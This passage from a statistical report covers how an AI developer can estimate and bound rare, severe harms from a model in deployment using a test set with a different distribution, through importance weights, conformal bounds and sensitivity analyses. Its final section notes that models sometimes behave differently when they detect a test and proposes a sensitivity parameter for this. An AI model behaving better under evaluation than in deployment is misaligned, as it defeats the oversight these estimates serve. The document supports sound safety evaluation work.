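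The resulting bias in a tail quantile can be very large. With λ = 1/2 in the running example, the weighted share of cases above s becomes s^−1.5, and the one-in-ten-thousand quantile rises from 100 to about 464. The relative standard error of the share above 100 falls only from 26% to 24%, because the severe cases already had small weights. The usual effective sample size rises from 1,500 to about 1,780, so it makes the more biased estimate look better.

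In the swapped example, flattening does replace an infinite variance with a finite one. The estimated quantile is again about 464, but the true value is now 10,000. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 464, not move it toward 10,000.

Capping large weights has a similar drawback, because it introduces systematic bias (*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, 2026). *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* reduces this bias by replacing the largest weights with values expected from the fitted Pareto tail, instead of a single cap. The effect of either method on an estimate of harm depends on which cases have the largest weights. In the running example these are the mildest cases, so a modest cap would barely affect the tail, but in the swapped example they are the most severe, so capping would lower the estimated risk.

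### Intervals based on few severe cases

Refitting the tilt in every bootstrap resample accounts for uncertainty about the slope without a variance formula. But the bootstrap only resamples observed cases, so it would put the chance of severe harm from ordinary inputs at zero, because none of the 1,000 in the half-adversarial test set caused any. In the swapped example, it would give a finite standard error for an estimate with infinite variance.

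The bootstrap also becomes coarse far out in the tail. In the running example, the pooled estimate of the one-in-a-million quantile is usually the second or third largest severity in the data. The resampled estimates therefore take only a few distinct values, and the ends of the interval depend on how severe the few largest cases happened to be.

In Chen and Liu's gamma simulations, pooled intervals based on variance formulas had the intended coverage at the median but too little at the 95% quantile. The variance estimates for that quantile were on average within 10% of the truth, so the standard errors were not generally too small. A likely explanation is that a sample with few extreme values produces both a low quantile estimate and a small standard error. If so, the intervals would miss mostly by being too low, which would understate harm.

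### Dividing a scoring budget

Suppose the developer can afford to score 4,000 cases in total and will estimate a tilt in log severity. The relative standard errors are as follows:

| Test cases | Deployment cases | Share above 100 | Share above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 43% | – |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 36% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 38% | 82% |

For severity 100, an even split between test and deployment cases is close to the best. Test cases supply the severe outcomes and deployment cases supply most of the information about the slope, so having too few of either increases the standard error. For rarer harms, the shortage of severe outcomes is the main source of error, and the developer should score a larger share of test cases.

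These calculations don't count the value of deployment cases for revealing that the tilt is wrong. With 1,000 deployment cases, only about ten would exceed severity 10, too few for a useful check of the fitted tail. Reducing the standard error by two or three percentage points isn't worth losing most of that check, so a developer who doubts the tilt should score more deployment cases than the table suggests.

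### Test sets with known likelihoods

Because a known ratio is so valuable, the developer may prefer importance sampling, which means designing the sampling distribution instead of estimating how an existing test set differs from deployment. The ideal test set for severity s would contain only cases above s, in the same proportions as in deployment. Every weight would then equal ε and the variance would be zero, but the developer would already need to know ε to compute the weights.

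An imperfect design can still reduce the standard error a lot. Among test sets with power-law tails, the best one for estimating the share above 100 in the running example would have about 39% of its cases above 100. With 2,000 cases and known weights, the relative standard error would be about 8%, compared with 26% for the original test set. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) also favours oversampling the right tail when estimating a high quantile.

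A developer can obtain known weights by sampling deployment records with chosen probabilities, which leaves no tilt to estimate. Suppose the developer ranks 200,000 conversations by an automatic risk score, then scores the top 1,000 for harm along with a random 1,000 of the other 199,000. Each case in the first group represents one conversation, and each in the second represents 199. But a single severe outcome in the second group would add 199/200,000 to the estimated rate, or about one in a thousand, which is ten times the tail probability of interest. The design is efficient only if nearly all severe harm occurs in conversations with high risk scores.

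### Importance sampling for language models

The probability that a language model gives any particular response can be computed. A developer can therefore sample from a distribution in which harm is more common and weight each response by the exact ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the sampling distribution. Angell and colleagues report that this method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. If the same reduction applied at that probability, 500 weighted responses would be as informative as 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. The relative standard error would still be 100% to 140%, which is enough to indicate the order of magnitude.

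The saving varies with the task. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define it as p(1 − p)/σ², where p is the true probability and σ²/N is the variance of an estimate from N samples. They gave each method 14,336 samples per run to estimate a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000 for a small story-writing model. Over 40 runs, the importance sampling estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. By the same formula, this is a saving factor of about 0.6, so importance sampling was less precise than direct sampling. Their own method samples from the original model but devotes more of the sampling to partial responses that seem likely to end in harm. Its best version achieved a factor of 2.2.

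Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of harm changes after sampling. For another prompt, importance sampling estimated the original event's probability to within about 3%. They then lowered the threshold for harm and reused the same samples. The true probability was 28.9 in 100,000, but the estimate was 12.1 in 100,000, or 58% too low, because the sampling distribution rarely produced the milder responses that now counted as harmful. Most versions of their own method were within about 2%. A developer who wants quantiles at several levels faces the same risk if the test set concentrates on the most extreme outcomes.

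Importance sampling can also be applied to the inputs if their distribution is known. Wu and Hilton did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), using small models and artificial input distributions. They estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with about 65,000 model calls, and checked the estimates against 4.3 billion direct samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than the alternatives they tried. However, before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, which a developer would not have.

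One reason for the adjustment was that many raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, even though the estimate is uninformative. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite for zero estimates and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The ranking of methods changed with that choice: a method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, and a less biased one often did best when the penalties were about equal.

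Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), measured the probability of harm under a series of distributions where it is common and extrapolated to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and also beat importance sampling. But they scored each method on how well it separated prompts that produced harm at least once in 100,000 tries from prompts that never did, and a method can do this well while still misstating the probabilities. The straight line they extrapolated is also an empirical pattern from one small model.

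More efficient sampling of responses reduces only part of the error in a deployment estimate. Suppose the developer draws k test inputs with known weights w(x) and makes an unbiased estimate of each input's probability of severe harm, r(x), with variance v(x). The variance of the weighted average is

(1/k) · {Var_P[w(X)·r(X)] + E_P[w(X)²·v(X)]}.

Importance sampling of responses can bring the second term close to zero. The first term comes from differences between inputs, and only testing more inputs or choosing them better can reduce it.

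## Upper bounds with a stated error probability

A standard error describes how much an estimate varies, but a decision to release a system may call for a limit that the true quantile is unlikely to exceed. An upper bound with error probability δ is a number U, computed from the data, for which

P(s_ε > U) ≤ δ.

The true quantile s_ε is fixed, but the bound U varies from sample to sample. If δ is 5% and a developer repeated the whole study many times, U would be too low at most one time in twenty. When the sample comes from deployment itself, such bounds need no assumption about the shape of the tail. Researchers have extended them to covariate shift, but have tested the extensions only on events far more common than one in ten thousand.

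### The order-statistic bound

Suppose n independent cases all come from deployment and severity is continuous. As in the 3/n rule, the probability that none of them exceeds s_ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the largest observed severity is an upper bound on s_ε with error probability at most δ if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 5%, this requires at least 29,956 cases. With fewer cases, even the largest observed severity is too likely to fall below s_ε to serve as a bound.

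With more cases, the developer can use a less extreme severity. The k-th largest is too low only if fewer than k cases exceed s_ε, so it is valid when

Σ C(n, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(n−j) ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

The table applies this rule to the running example, where the true one-in-ten-thousand quantile is 100.

| Scored deployment cases | Severity used as the 95% bound | Typical (median) bound |
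|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | no finite bound |
| 30,000 | largest | 208 |
| 100,000 | 5th largest | 146 |
| 1,000,000 | 84th largest | 109 |

With the 2,000 deployment cases in the running example, the developer can bound quantiles only down to about the one-in-670 level. On a capped rubric, the top grade is always a valid upper bound, but an uninformative one.

The prediction sets of Tibshirani and colleagues have a weaker guarantee, which averages over both the sample and the next case. The next case exceeds the largest of n severities with probability 1/(n + 1), so 9,999 cases are enough to bring this average probability down to one in ten thousand. But the largest of 9,999 severities falls below the true 99.99% quantile in 37% of samples. A developer who will draw one sample and make one decision needs the stronger guarantee.

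### Bounding every quantile at once

A developer who also wants bounds at several levels, or on the average severity of the worst 1% of cases, can bound the whole quantile function. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin, √(ln(2/δ)/2n), at every level. The bound at level ε is finite only if this margin is no larger than ε, which takes about 184 million cases when ε is one in ten thousand. The Berk–Jones method uses the exact distribution of each ranked severity, so its margins shrink in the tails, and tens of thousands of cases are enough for a finite bound at that level.

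Chen and colleagues use such bounds to control a model's output. They generate several responses from the model, discard those whose automatic toxicity score exceeds a cutoff, and set the cutoff so that an upper confidence limit on the tail of the human ratings stays below a target. Their own method computes this limit from a weighted sum of the ranked ratings. It was less conservative than the other two methods in their experiments, but their theorem guarantees its error probability only in large samples.

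Chen and colleagues tested quantiles up to the 90% level on 10,000 prompts, using a second toxicity model in place of human raters. They assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the scored prompts, so the guarantee does not cover a test set built to provoke harm. They also assume that ratings have an upper limit. A bound on the average of the worst cases needs this limit, because an extremely rare and enormous loss could raise that average without appearing in the sample. An order-statistic bound on a quantile does not need it.

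### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use quantile bounds to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. Using 3,500 scored queries, they wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The instructions with the best helpfulness score failed this requirement on new queries, but the most helpful ones that satisfied the bound met it. This version also assumes no distribution shift.

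Their extension to covariate shift uses scored test cases and unscored deployment inputs:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, and compute a lower and an upper limit for every weight w(x). All the limits hold together with probability 1 − δ_w. Use the midpoint ŵ(x) as the estimate.
2. Choose B at least as large as the largest estimated weight, and keep each test case with probability ŵ(x)/B. This is rejection sampling, and the surviving cases imitate a deployment sample.
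3. From the survivors, compute a lower limit F_L(s) on the share of cases with severity at most s. It holds for every s with probability 1 − δ.
4. Let h be the width of the widest weight interval. If h is below 1, subtract h/(1 − h) from F_L(s), and replace any negative result with 0.
5. Report the smallest s at which the corrected limit is at least 1 − ε.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. In step 4, the published formula takes the smaller of the difference and zero, which must be a misprint for the larger.

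Zollo and colleagues tested the extension with 40,000 scored queries from a general dialogue dataset and 38,961 unscored red-team prompts, which represented the target distribution. Their 90% confidence upper bound on the median toxicity was 0.0154, and the observed median was 0.0008. A bound that ignored the shift was slightly too low. A single comparison can't confirm the 90% figure, and a median is much easier to bound than a tail quantile.

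Step 4 is a serious obstacle in the tail. The correction is the same at every severity, so if h/(1 − h) is larger than ε, the corrected limit never reaches 1 − ε and the bound is infinite. Suppose the developer with the half-adversarial test set sorts 200,000 deployment inputs into the two types and finds that 1% are adversarial. A 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.96% to 1.04%, which makes each weight interval about 0.0017 wide. That is narrow by ordinary standards but seventeen times too wide for a finite bound at one in ten thousand.

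### The cost of rejection sampling

On average, rejection sampling keeps n/B of the n test cases. In the running example, the weight is 2/s and B is 2, so it keeps about 1,000 of the 2,000 test cases. It discards a much larger share of the severe cases because they have the smallest weights. About 20 test cases are above severity 100, and the expected number kept is 0.1.

If the survivors of rejection sampling imitate deployment, severe harm is as rare among them as in deployment, so the developer needs 30,000 survivors for a bound at one in ten thousand. Getting them takes about 30,000 × B scored test cases, or 60,000 here. Since B can't be less than 1, rejection sampling never requires fewer scored cases than sampling deployment directly. It is useful when deployment cases can't be scored, but it loses the advantage of a test set rich in severe harm.

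### Testing weighted losses by betting

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep every test case and weight its loss instead. Their method bounds an average, so the developer first has to restate the quantile claim. By definition, s_ε ≤ s exactly when Q(S > s) ≤ ε. The share Q(S > s) is the average of the exceedance indicator 1{S > s} over deployment, and under covariate shift it equals the weighted test average

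E_P[w(X)·1{S > s}],

which the developer can test with scored test cases. The indicator is at most 1 even if severity has no upper limit.

The weighted indicators are no longer all 0 or 1, so the binomial calculation behind the order-statistic bound doesn't apply. Almeida and colleagues use a test based on betting. Divide each weighted indicator by B to get a loss L_i between 0 and 1, whose average should be at most ε/B. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it, case by case, by

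1 − ν_i·(L_i − ε/B),

where the stake ν_i is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier cases. The capital grows when losses are small. If the true exceedance rate is above ε, every bet is unfavourable on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A capital of 20 therefore supports the claim that s_ε ≤ s with 95% confidence.

To find a bound, the developer fixes a list of severities in advance, tests them from the highest down, and stops at the first failure. The last severity to pass is the bound, and the number of severities tested does not affect the error probability. Cases should be in random order, because if a test set combined several benchmarks and the harmless one came first, the capital could reach 20 before any harmful case appeared.

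The value of B matters a great deal in the tail, because each bet multiplies the capital by at most 1 + ε/B even if no case exceeds s. With B = 2 and ε = 0.0001, the capital is at most 1.11 after 2,000 cases and needs about 60,000 cases to reach 20, the same number that rejection sampling requires.

A developer can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed by dividing by the largest weight that a case above s could have, instead of by B. In the running example, cases above severity 200 have weights of at most 0.01, so 2,000 test cases would usually be enough to establish 200 as an upper bound for the one-in-ten-thousand quantile, whereas 2,000 deployment cases give no finite bound. This works only if the developer knows that severe cases have small weights. In the half-adversarial test set, ordinary inputs have a weight of 1.98 and might cause severe harm, so the developer would still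 need about 59,000 cases.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) replaces the largest weight with an average over the part of the deployment population where weights are largest. This helps if only a few inputs have extreme weights. In the running example, however, the mildest cases have the largest weights, and the average is still almost 2 for a one-in-ten-thousand event.

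### Fraud and image results

Almeida and colleagues first tested their method on a bank fraud dataset, split by customers' credit risk so that only the input distribution differed between groups. They wanted a false positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For high-risk customers, a method that ignored the shift produced about twice the intended rate. Weighting and rejection sampling both met the limit in nearly all cases, and weighting missed less fraud. The exception was the medium-risk group, where the rate was about 0.25 percentage points too high, probably because of errors in the weights. This excess is small relative to a 5% limit, but it is 25 times a rate of one in ten thousand.

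The second test used six styles of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. The model returned a set of possible labels, which was supposed to omit the true label at most 10% of the time. Each style in turn served as the deployment population, while the scored sample included all six. For four of the styles, the error rate exceeded 10% even with weighting, because the relation between image and label also differed between styles. Weighting still brought the rate closer to 10% than ignoring the shift did. It also gave smaller label sets than rejection sampling, but Almeida and colleagues warn that using the data more efficiently can make violations worse when the covariate shift assumption does not hold.

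The guarantee assumes accurate weights and a known B. In the experiments, B was the largest estimated weight, which may be too small. Raising B to as much as three times that value made the bounds steadily more conservative.

### Clipping weights that have no upper limit

If the density ratio has no upper limit, there is no valid B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, replace w(x) with the smaller of w(x) and a chosen limit B. They build this limit into the least-squares estimate of the ratio instead of capping the weights afterwards. Clipping discards part of the deployment distribution, and the amount is

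Δ = E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)] = 1 − E_P[min(w(X), B)].

The second form is easy to estimate because it is 1 minus the average clipped weight over test inputs. The developer then compensates by raising the quantile level from 1 − ε to 1 − ε + Δ̂ + 5a, where Δ̂ is the estimate of Δ and a is an allowance for sampling error.

Wang and Goel tested this on photographs from wildlife cameras, with new camera locations as the deployment population and a target coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, clipping kept coverage closer to 80% than the alternatives did, including unclipped weights. Coverage was well below the target when B was 40 or 80.

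For a tail quantile, the adjusted level must stay below 1, so Δ + 5a must be less than ε. In the swapped version of the running example, where the test set is milder than deployment and the weight is s/2, Δ = 1/(4B), so a bound at one in ten thousand requires B above 2,500. The number of scored cases in Wang and Goel's theorem grows at least as fast as B/a². Ignoring constants, that means at least tens of trillions of cases.

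### Known and estimated weights

The guarantees differ in what the developer must know about the shift.

| Method | Shift allowed | What it assumes about the weights | Rarest event tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal tail risk control | none | – | 1 in 10 |
| Prompt Risk Control, basic version | none | – | 1 in 13 |
| Prompt Risk Control, extended | covariate shift | estimated, with valid limits | 1 in 2 |
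| Weighted losses with betting | covariate shift | known, with a known maximum | 1 in 20 |
| Clipped weights | covariate shift | estimated, from a family containing the true ratio | 1 in 5 |

The two methods that allow estimated weights require extra assumptions. To compute limits on the weights, Zollo and colleagues group inputs into bins and choose a constant for how much the densities can vary within a bin. Almeida and colleagues point out that there is no theory for choosing either the bins or the constant. Wang and Goel's guaranteed coverage falls by 2√(2d) if the family they use doesn't contain the true ratio, where d measures the misfit. To keep this loss below one in ten thousand, d would have to be about one in a billion.

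Known weights do not guarantee a useful bound either. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) controls the average loss with a known ratio, but its error term is proportional to the largest weight. With 10,000 cases and 100 candidate thresholds, the term is 0.018 even when every weight is 1. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026), the leading error depends on the average squared weight over all inputs. That average is 4/3 in the running example, so 2,000 cases give an error of roughly 0.026. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also uses the squared weights of all cases, including harmless ones. These margins are acceptable for error rates of 10% or 20%, but they are hundreds of times larger than ε.

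Combining these methods would handle estimated weights better in the tail. An exceedance indicator is never negative, so replacing each weight with its upper confidence limit cannot lower the estimated rate. The developer can then run the betting test with these limits. If the limits come from separate data, the error probability is at most δ + δ_w. In the half-adversarial example, with 200,000 deployment inputs, using the limits raises the adversarial weight from 0.020 to about 0.021 and the ordinary weight by less than 0.1%. The estimated rate rises by less than 5%, whereas the correction in Prompt Risk Control makes the bound infinite.

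Valid upper limits require some structure in the shift. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a system that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping its error rate below a limit. They prove that if the developer knows only a maximum for the weights, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify every system that qualifies, however large the samples. Certification becomes possible if the developer divides the inputs into groups in advance and the weight is constant within each group. Their theorem doesn't cover tail quantiles, but even for ordinary error rates, having to estimate the weights greatly reduced the number of certifications. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated weights, and it issued no false certificates with either.

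## How wrong shift assumptions change the estimate

Standard errors and guaranteed bounds account for sampling error but assume that the shift has been specified correctly. In the running example, the pooled estimate of the one-in-ten-thousand quantile is 100 with a standard error of 18, which does not include any error from a wrong tilt. A sensitivity analysis replaces the single assumption with a range of assumptions and shows how much the estimate changes across that range. The developer has to choose the width of the range, which is a sensitivity parameter.

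The analyses below relax the assumptions about the tilt, the individual weights, the deployment distribution as a whole, and the model's behaviour on a given input. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are for unlimited data, so they exclude sampling error.

### Changing the slope and form of the tilt

If the shift is a tilt in log s with slope β, the share of deployment cases worse than s is s^−(1−β). The tail quantile, which a share ε of deployment cases exceed, is therefore ε^(−1/(1−β)).

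| Slope | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 464 | 10,000 |
| −0.9 | 127 | 1,438 |
| −1 (true value) | 100 | 1,000 |
| −1.1 | 80 | 720 |
| −1.5 | 40 | 251 |

The slope's standard error of 0.057 alone gives a 95% interval slightly wider than the range from −0.9 to −1.1. A range meant to cover a wrong assumption should be wider still.

The form of the tilt can be wrong too. Fokianos and Kaimi studied how an incorrect form affects the estimates and tests of a tilt's parameters. *Density ratio model selection* (Fokianos, 2007) shows that a misspecified form introduces bias and reduces efficiency, and proposes choosing the form with model selection criteria. A developer might select a tilt from the Box–Cox family, which can also serve as a sensitivity range. With the threshold set to 1, the family's tilt functions are (s^λ − 1)/λ. The table shows what a developer would get by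 fitting each form to the running example by logistic regression with a very large test sample. Each fit matches the true deployment average of its own tilt function.

| λ | Estimated 1-in-10,000 quantile | Predicted number above severity 10 among 2,000 deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2,800 | 63 |
| −0.5 | 1,080 | 40 |
| −0.2 | 270 | 27 |
| 0 (true form) | 100 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 |

The developer should see about 20 deployment cases above severity 10, give or take 4.5. That count would normally rule out the first two rows, but it can't reliably rule out λ = −0.2 or λ = 0.2. Reasonable forms therefore give estimates from about 50 to 270, a much wider range than the 80 to 127 from varying the slope.

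Zhang and Chen describe inference with the density ratio model as effective even when the tilt functions are imperfect. Chen and Liu's simulations with wrong tilt functions support this for quantiles between the 5% and 95% levels, but the table shows that it can fail at one in ten thousand. Adding more tilt functions helps only partly, because it makes the estimates less precise. For soybean data, where the right form is unknown, *A Semiparametric Functional Generalized Linear Model for Multi-Population Data* (2026) uses a richer set of tilt functions and checks whether alternatives change the results. A developer can likewise report the tail quantile under every form that fits the data.

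### Letting each weight be wrong by a factor

Another approach drops the formula for the error and limits only its size. Let w be the assumed weight of a case and w* the true one, and suppose that for every case

w/Γ ≤ w* ≤ Γw,

where Γ is at least 1. At Γ = 1 the assumed weights are exactly right. This is a version of the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 for studies of treatment effects. Tan limited the factor by which an unmeasured variable could change the odds of treatment. Here the corresponding odds are those that a pooled case came from deployment, and they are proportional to the weight.

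The worst case for a given severity s raises the weight of every case above s by the factor Γ. The estimated share of deployment cases above s then rises from Q(S > s) to Γ·Q(S > s). The weights must still average 1, so the remaining cases lose a little weight, but for a rare event the loss is tiny and well within the limits. The largest possible quantile at level ε is therefore the original quantile at level ε/Γ. By the rule that making an event x times rarer multiplies its severity by about x^γ,

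largest quantile ≈ Γ^γ · s_ε, smallest quantile ≈ s_ε / Γ^γ,

where γ is the tail index in deployment. In the running example γ is 1/2, so Γ = 2 gives a range from about 71 to 141. The same Γ with a tail index of 1 would give 50 to 200. A developer doesn't need to know γ to compute the limits, because the weighted data can be read at levels ε/Γ and εΓ instead. But reading them at ε/Γ leaves even fewer severe cases to rely on.

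The lower and upper limits on the weights need not be symmetric, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) uses separate limits. A developer who suspects deployment is worse than it seems could allow weights to be up to four times too small but only twice too large, which would give a range from 71 to 200.

A fixed Γ also allows for the same size of error at every severity, although the weights are least certain at the highest severities. If the true slope of the tilt were −0.9 instead of −1, the assumed weight at severity s would be too small by a factor of 0.95·s^0.1. This factor is about 1.5 at severity 100, passes 2 near severity 1,700 and keeps growing. If the true ratio levelled off at severity 50, the one-in-ten-thousand quantile would be 400, and Γ would have to be 16 for the bound to reach it.

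It's often easier to ask what value of Γ would change a decision. If the developer would not release a system whose one-in-ten-thousand quantile exceeded 300, the running example stays acceptable up to Γ = (300/100)^(1/γ), which is 9. With a tail index of 1, the limit would be only 3.

### Narrowing the limits with observed inputs

The simple limits can be too wide, because they allow weights that contradict what the developer knows about the inputs. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) gives an example in which a coin flip decides treatment and an observed variable X with variance σ² helps to predict the outcome. With Γ = 2, the average outcome under treatment can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.27. But the simple method gives an interval at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, which is ±0.86 for σ = 3, because it allows weights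 that would give X the wrong distribution.

Dorn and Guo prove that a single constraint is enough to find each limit on the average, although ruling out such weights appears to require infinitely many, one for every function of X. The weights must reproduce the average of one conditional quantile of the outcome, at level Γ/(Γ + 1) for the upper limit. Their limits are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is compatible with the data and the assumption. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) uses the same idea to carry results over to a new population. In its worst case, outcomes above a conditional quantile get the largest allowed weight and those below it get the smallest.

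For a tail probability the sharp limit has a simple form. Let r(x) be the test-set probability that input x leads to a severity above s, and assume that the input weights are right but that behaviour on each input may differ by up to Γ. Severe outcomes can then become at most Γ times as likely, while the other outcomes must keep at least 1/Γ of their probability. The largest deployment probability for that input is the smaller of

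Γ·r(x) and 1 − (1 − r(x))/Γ.

Averaging this per-input limit over deployment inputs gives the upper limit on the exceedance rate. The per-input limit is Γ·r(x) for inputs that rarely cause harm, where the sharp limit is no better than the simple one, and stays at 1 for inputs that always cause severe harm. If the text of an input determined its severity exactly, the sharp range in the running example would shrink to the single value 100. If half the severe cases came from inputs that always cause them and half from inputs that rarely do, Γ = 2 would raise the exceedance rate by a factor of 1.5, and the upper end of the range would be 122 instead of 141.

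The difficulty is estimating r(x) from few severe cases. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) objects that Dorn and Guo's procedure requires a parametric model of the conditional quantiles and does not handle discrete outcomes. Dorn and Guo acknowledge that their statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, although their limits also apply to discrete ones. They also show that poor quantile estimates make their interval too wide rather than too narrow. Similarly, if the developer uses an average r for each topic in the formula above instead of each input's own r(x), the upper limit can only rise.

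### Distances between whole distributions

A developer might prefer to assume only that the true deployment distribution is close to the estimated one. The developer can express this with a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of a reference distribution, here the estimated one. The best-known measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E[L·log L], where L is the alternative density divided by the reference density and the average is over the reference.

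To make a tail event with probability p as likely as possible, the worst distribution in the ball multiplies its probability by some θ and scales everything else down slightly. For small p, the divergence this uses up is approximately

p·(θ·log θ − θ + 1).

With p = 0.0001 and a radius of 0.001, the expression in brackets must equal 10, so θ is about 8.2. A shift within this small radius can therefore raise a probability of one in ten thousand about eightfold.

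The effect on the quantile is far worse. The worst distribution in the ball can raise the probability of a much rarer event to one in ten thousand. The radius needed depends on the logarithm of the increase, so a radius of 0.001 allows an increase by a factor of about e¹¹, or 60,000. In the running example, this moves the one-in-ten-thousand quantile from 100 to about 24,500. The same ball contains the distribution with a slope of −0.913, for which the quantile is only 123. That slope is about one and a half standard errors from −1, so the developer couldn't justify a much smaller ball from the data.

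Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that the choice of divergence decides how heavy the worst-case tail can be. They compare Kullback–Leibler with the Rényi divergences, defined for an order α above 1 as

log E[L^α] / (α − 1).

Rényi divergences of higher order α penalise large density ratios more heavily. If the reference distribution has tail index γ, the worst-case tail in a Rényi ball has index γ·α/(α − 1), whatever the radius. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a heavy-tailed distribution, however small, always contains distributions whose probability of exceeding s shrinks only as a power of log s. Around a light-tailed Gumbel distribution, the worst-case tail in a Kullback–Leibler ball has index 1, while the worst-case tail in a Rényi ball stays light.

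The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, find that for shifts measured this way, the worst-case index depends on how the distance between two severities is defined, not on the reference tail. The index is 1 when that distance is the ordinary difference between the severities.

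| Ball around the running example | Largest share above 100 | Largest 1-in-10,000 quantile | Largest 1-in-a-million quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rényi, order 5, radius 0.001 | 2.2 in 10,000 | 160 | 2,800 |
| Rényi, order 2, radius 0.001 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 345 | 32,000 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.01 | 4 in 10,000 | 262 | 11,900 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.001 | 8.2 in 10,000 | 24,500 | over 10²⁰⁰ |

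The Wasserstein radius in the table is half a percent of the average deployment severity of 2. None of these radii has an obvious meaning in terms of harm, and the answers for the one-in-a-million quantile range from 2,800 to a number with more than 200 digits.

Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing the order so that the worst-case index equals the upper end of the index's confidence interval, then estimating the radius from the data. With the 20 deployment cases above severity 10, that upper end is about 0.72, and the order would be about 3.3. They tried the procedure on 48 annual maxima of daily rainfall in south-west England. The ordinary estimate of the level exceeded once in 100 years was 98.6 mm, and the worst-case estimate was about 132 mm.

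Their most relevant simulation has a jump in severity, as when a harm becomes much larger once an agent gets into a company account. They drew 2,000 heavy-tailed values and added 50 to every value above 5. In most of the settings they tried, ordinary 95% intervals for the one-in-a-thousand quantile were far below the true value. The worst-case estimate was above the true value in every setting, sometimes by a large margin. They chose the order using outside knowledge that the mean was finite, and a developer may not know that about harm.

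*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) addresses the inflation by extrapolating a reference tail from a level where data are still plentiful, then using a divergence that excludes any heavier tail. As events become rarer, the worst-case risk for heavy tails then grows at nearly the same rate as the true risk. However, the method assumes that the tail index is right, so it wouldn't protect a developer who estimated the index from milder deployment cases when those above severity 10 came from the test distribution.

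### The total variation bound

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, tune a system so that its expected loss on the next case is at most α. Under an arbitrary shift, they prove that the expected loss is at most

α + B · Σ TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}), summed over the n scored cases,

where B is the largest possible loss and TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}) is the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the distributions of a scored case and the next one. If every scored case comes from the same distribution, the definition of total variation gives a tighter limit with just one distance in place of the sum. For exceedances B is 1, so the exceedance rate can rise by at most that distance.

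In the running example, the test and deployment distributions are 0.25 apart, so without weighting the bound would allow an exceedance rate of more than 25%. Weighting can bring the estimated distribution much closer to the true one, but rarely close enough. Changing the slope from −1 to −0.9 changes the distribution by a distance of 0.019, 190 times the one-in-ten-thousand probability, but moves the quantile only from 100 to 127. Moving one in ten thousand deployment cases to an arbitrarily high severity changes the distribution by at most 0.0001, but the quantile then has no upper limit.

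All these distances add up differences over every case, so ordinary cases dominate them. Γ is a more useful sensitivity parameter because it limits the error in the severe cases.

### Behaviour that changes outside tests

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so the distribution of severity given the input may also change between testing and deployment. To represent this, the developer can multiply the test-set density of severity s given the input by s^ζ and rescale it to total 1. At ζ = 0, behaviour is the same in both settings. At ζ = 0.5, an outcome ten times as severe as another becomes about three times as likely relative to it as it was in testing. Negative values mean that the model behaves better in deployment. The developer chooses several values of ζ in advance and repeats the estimate with each, because deployment inputs alone may not determine ζ.

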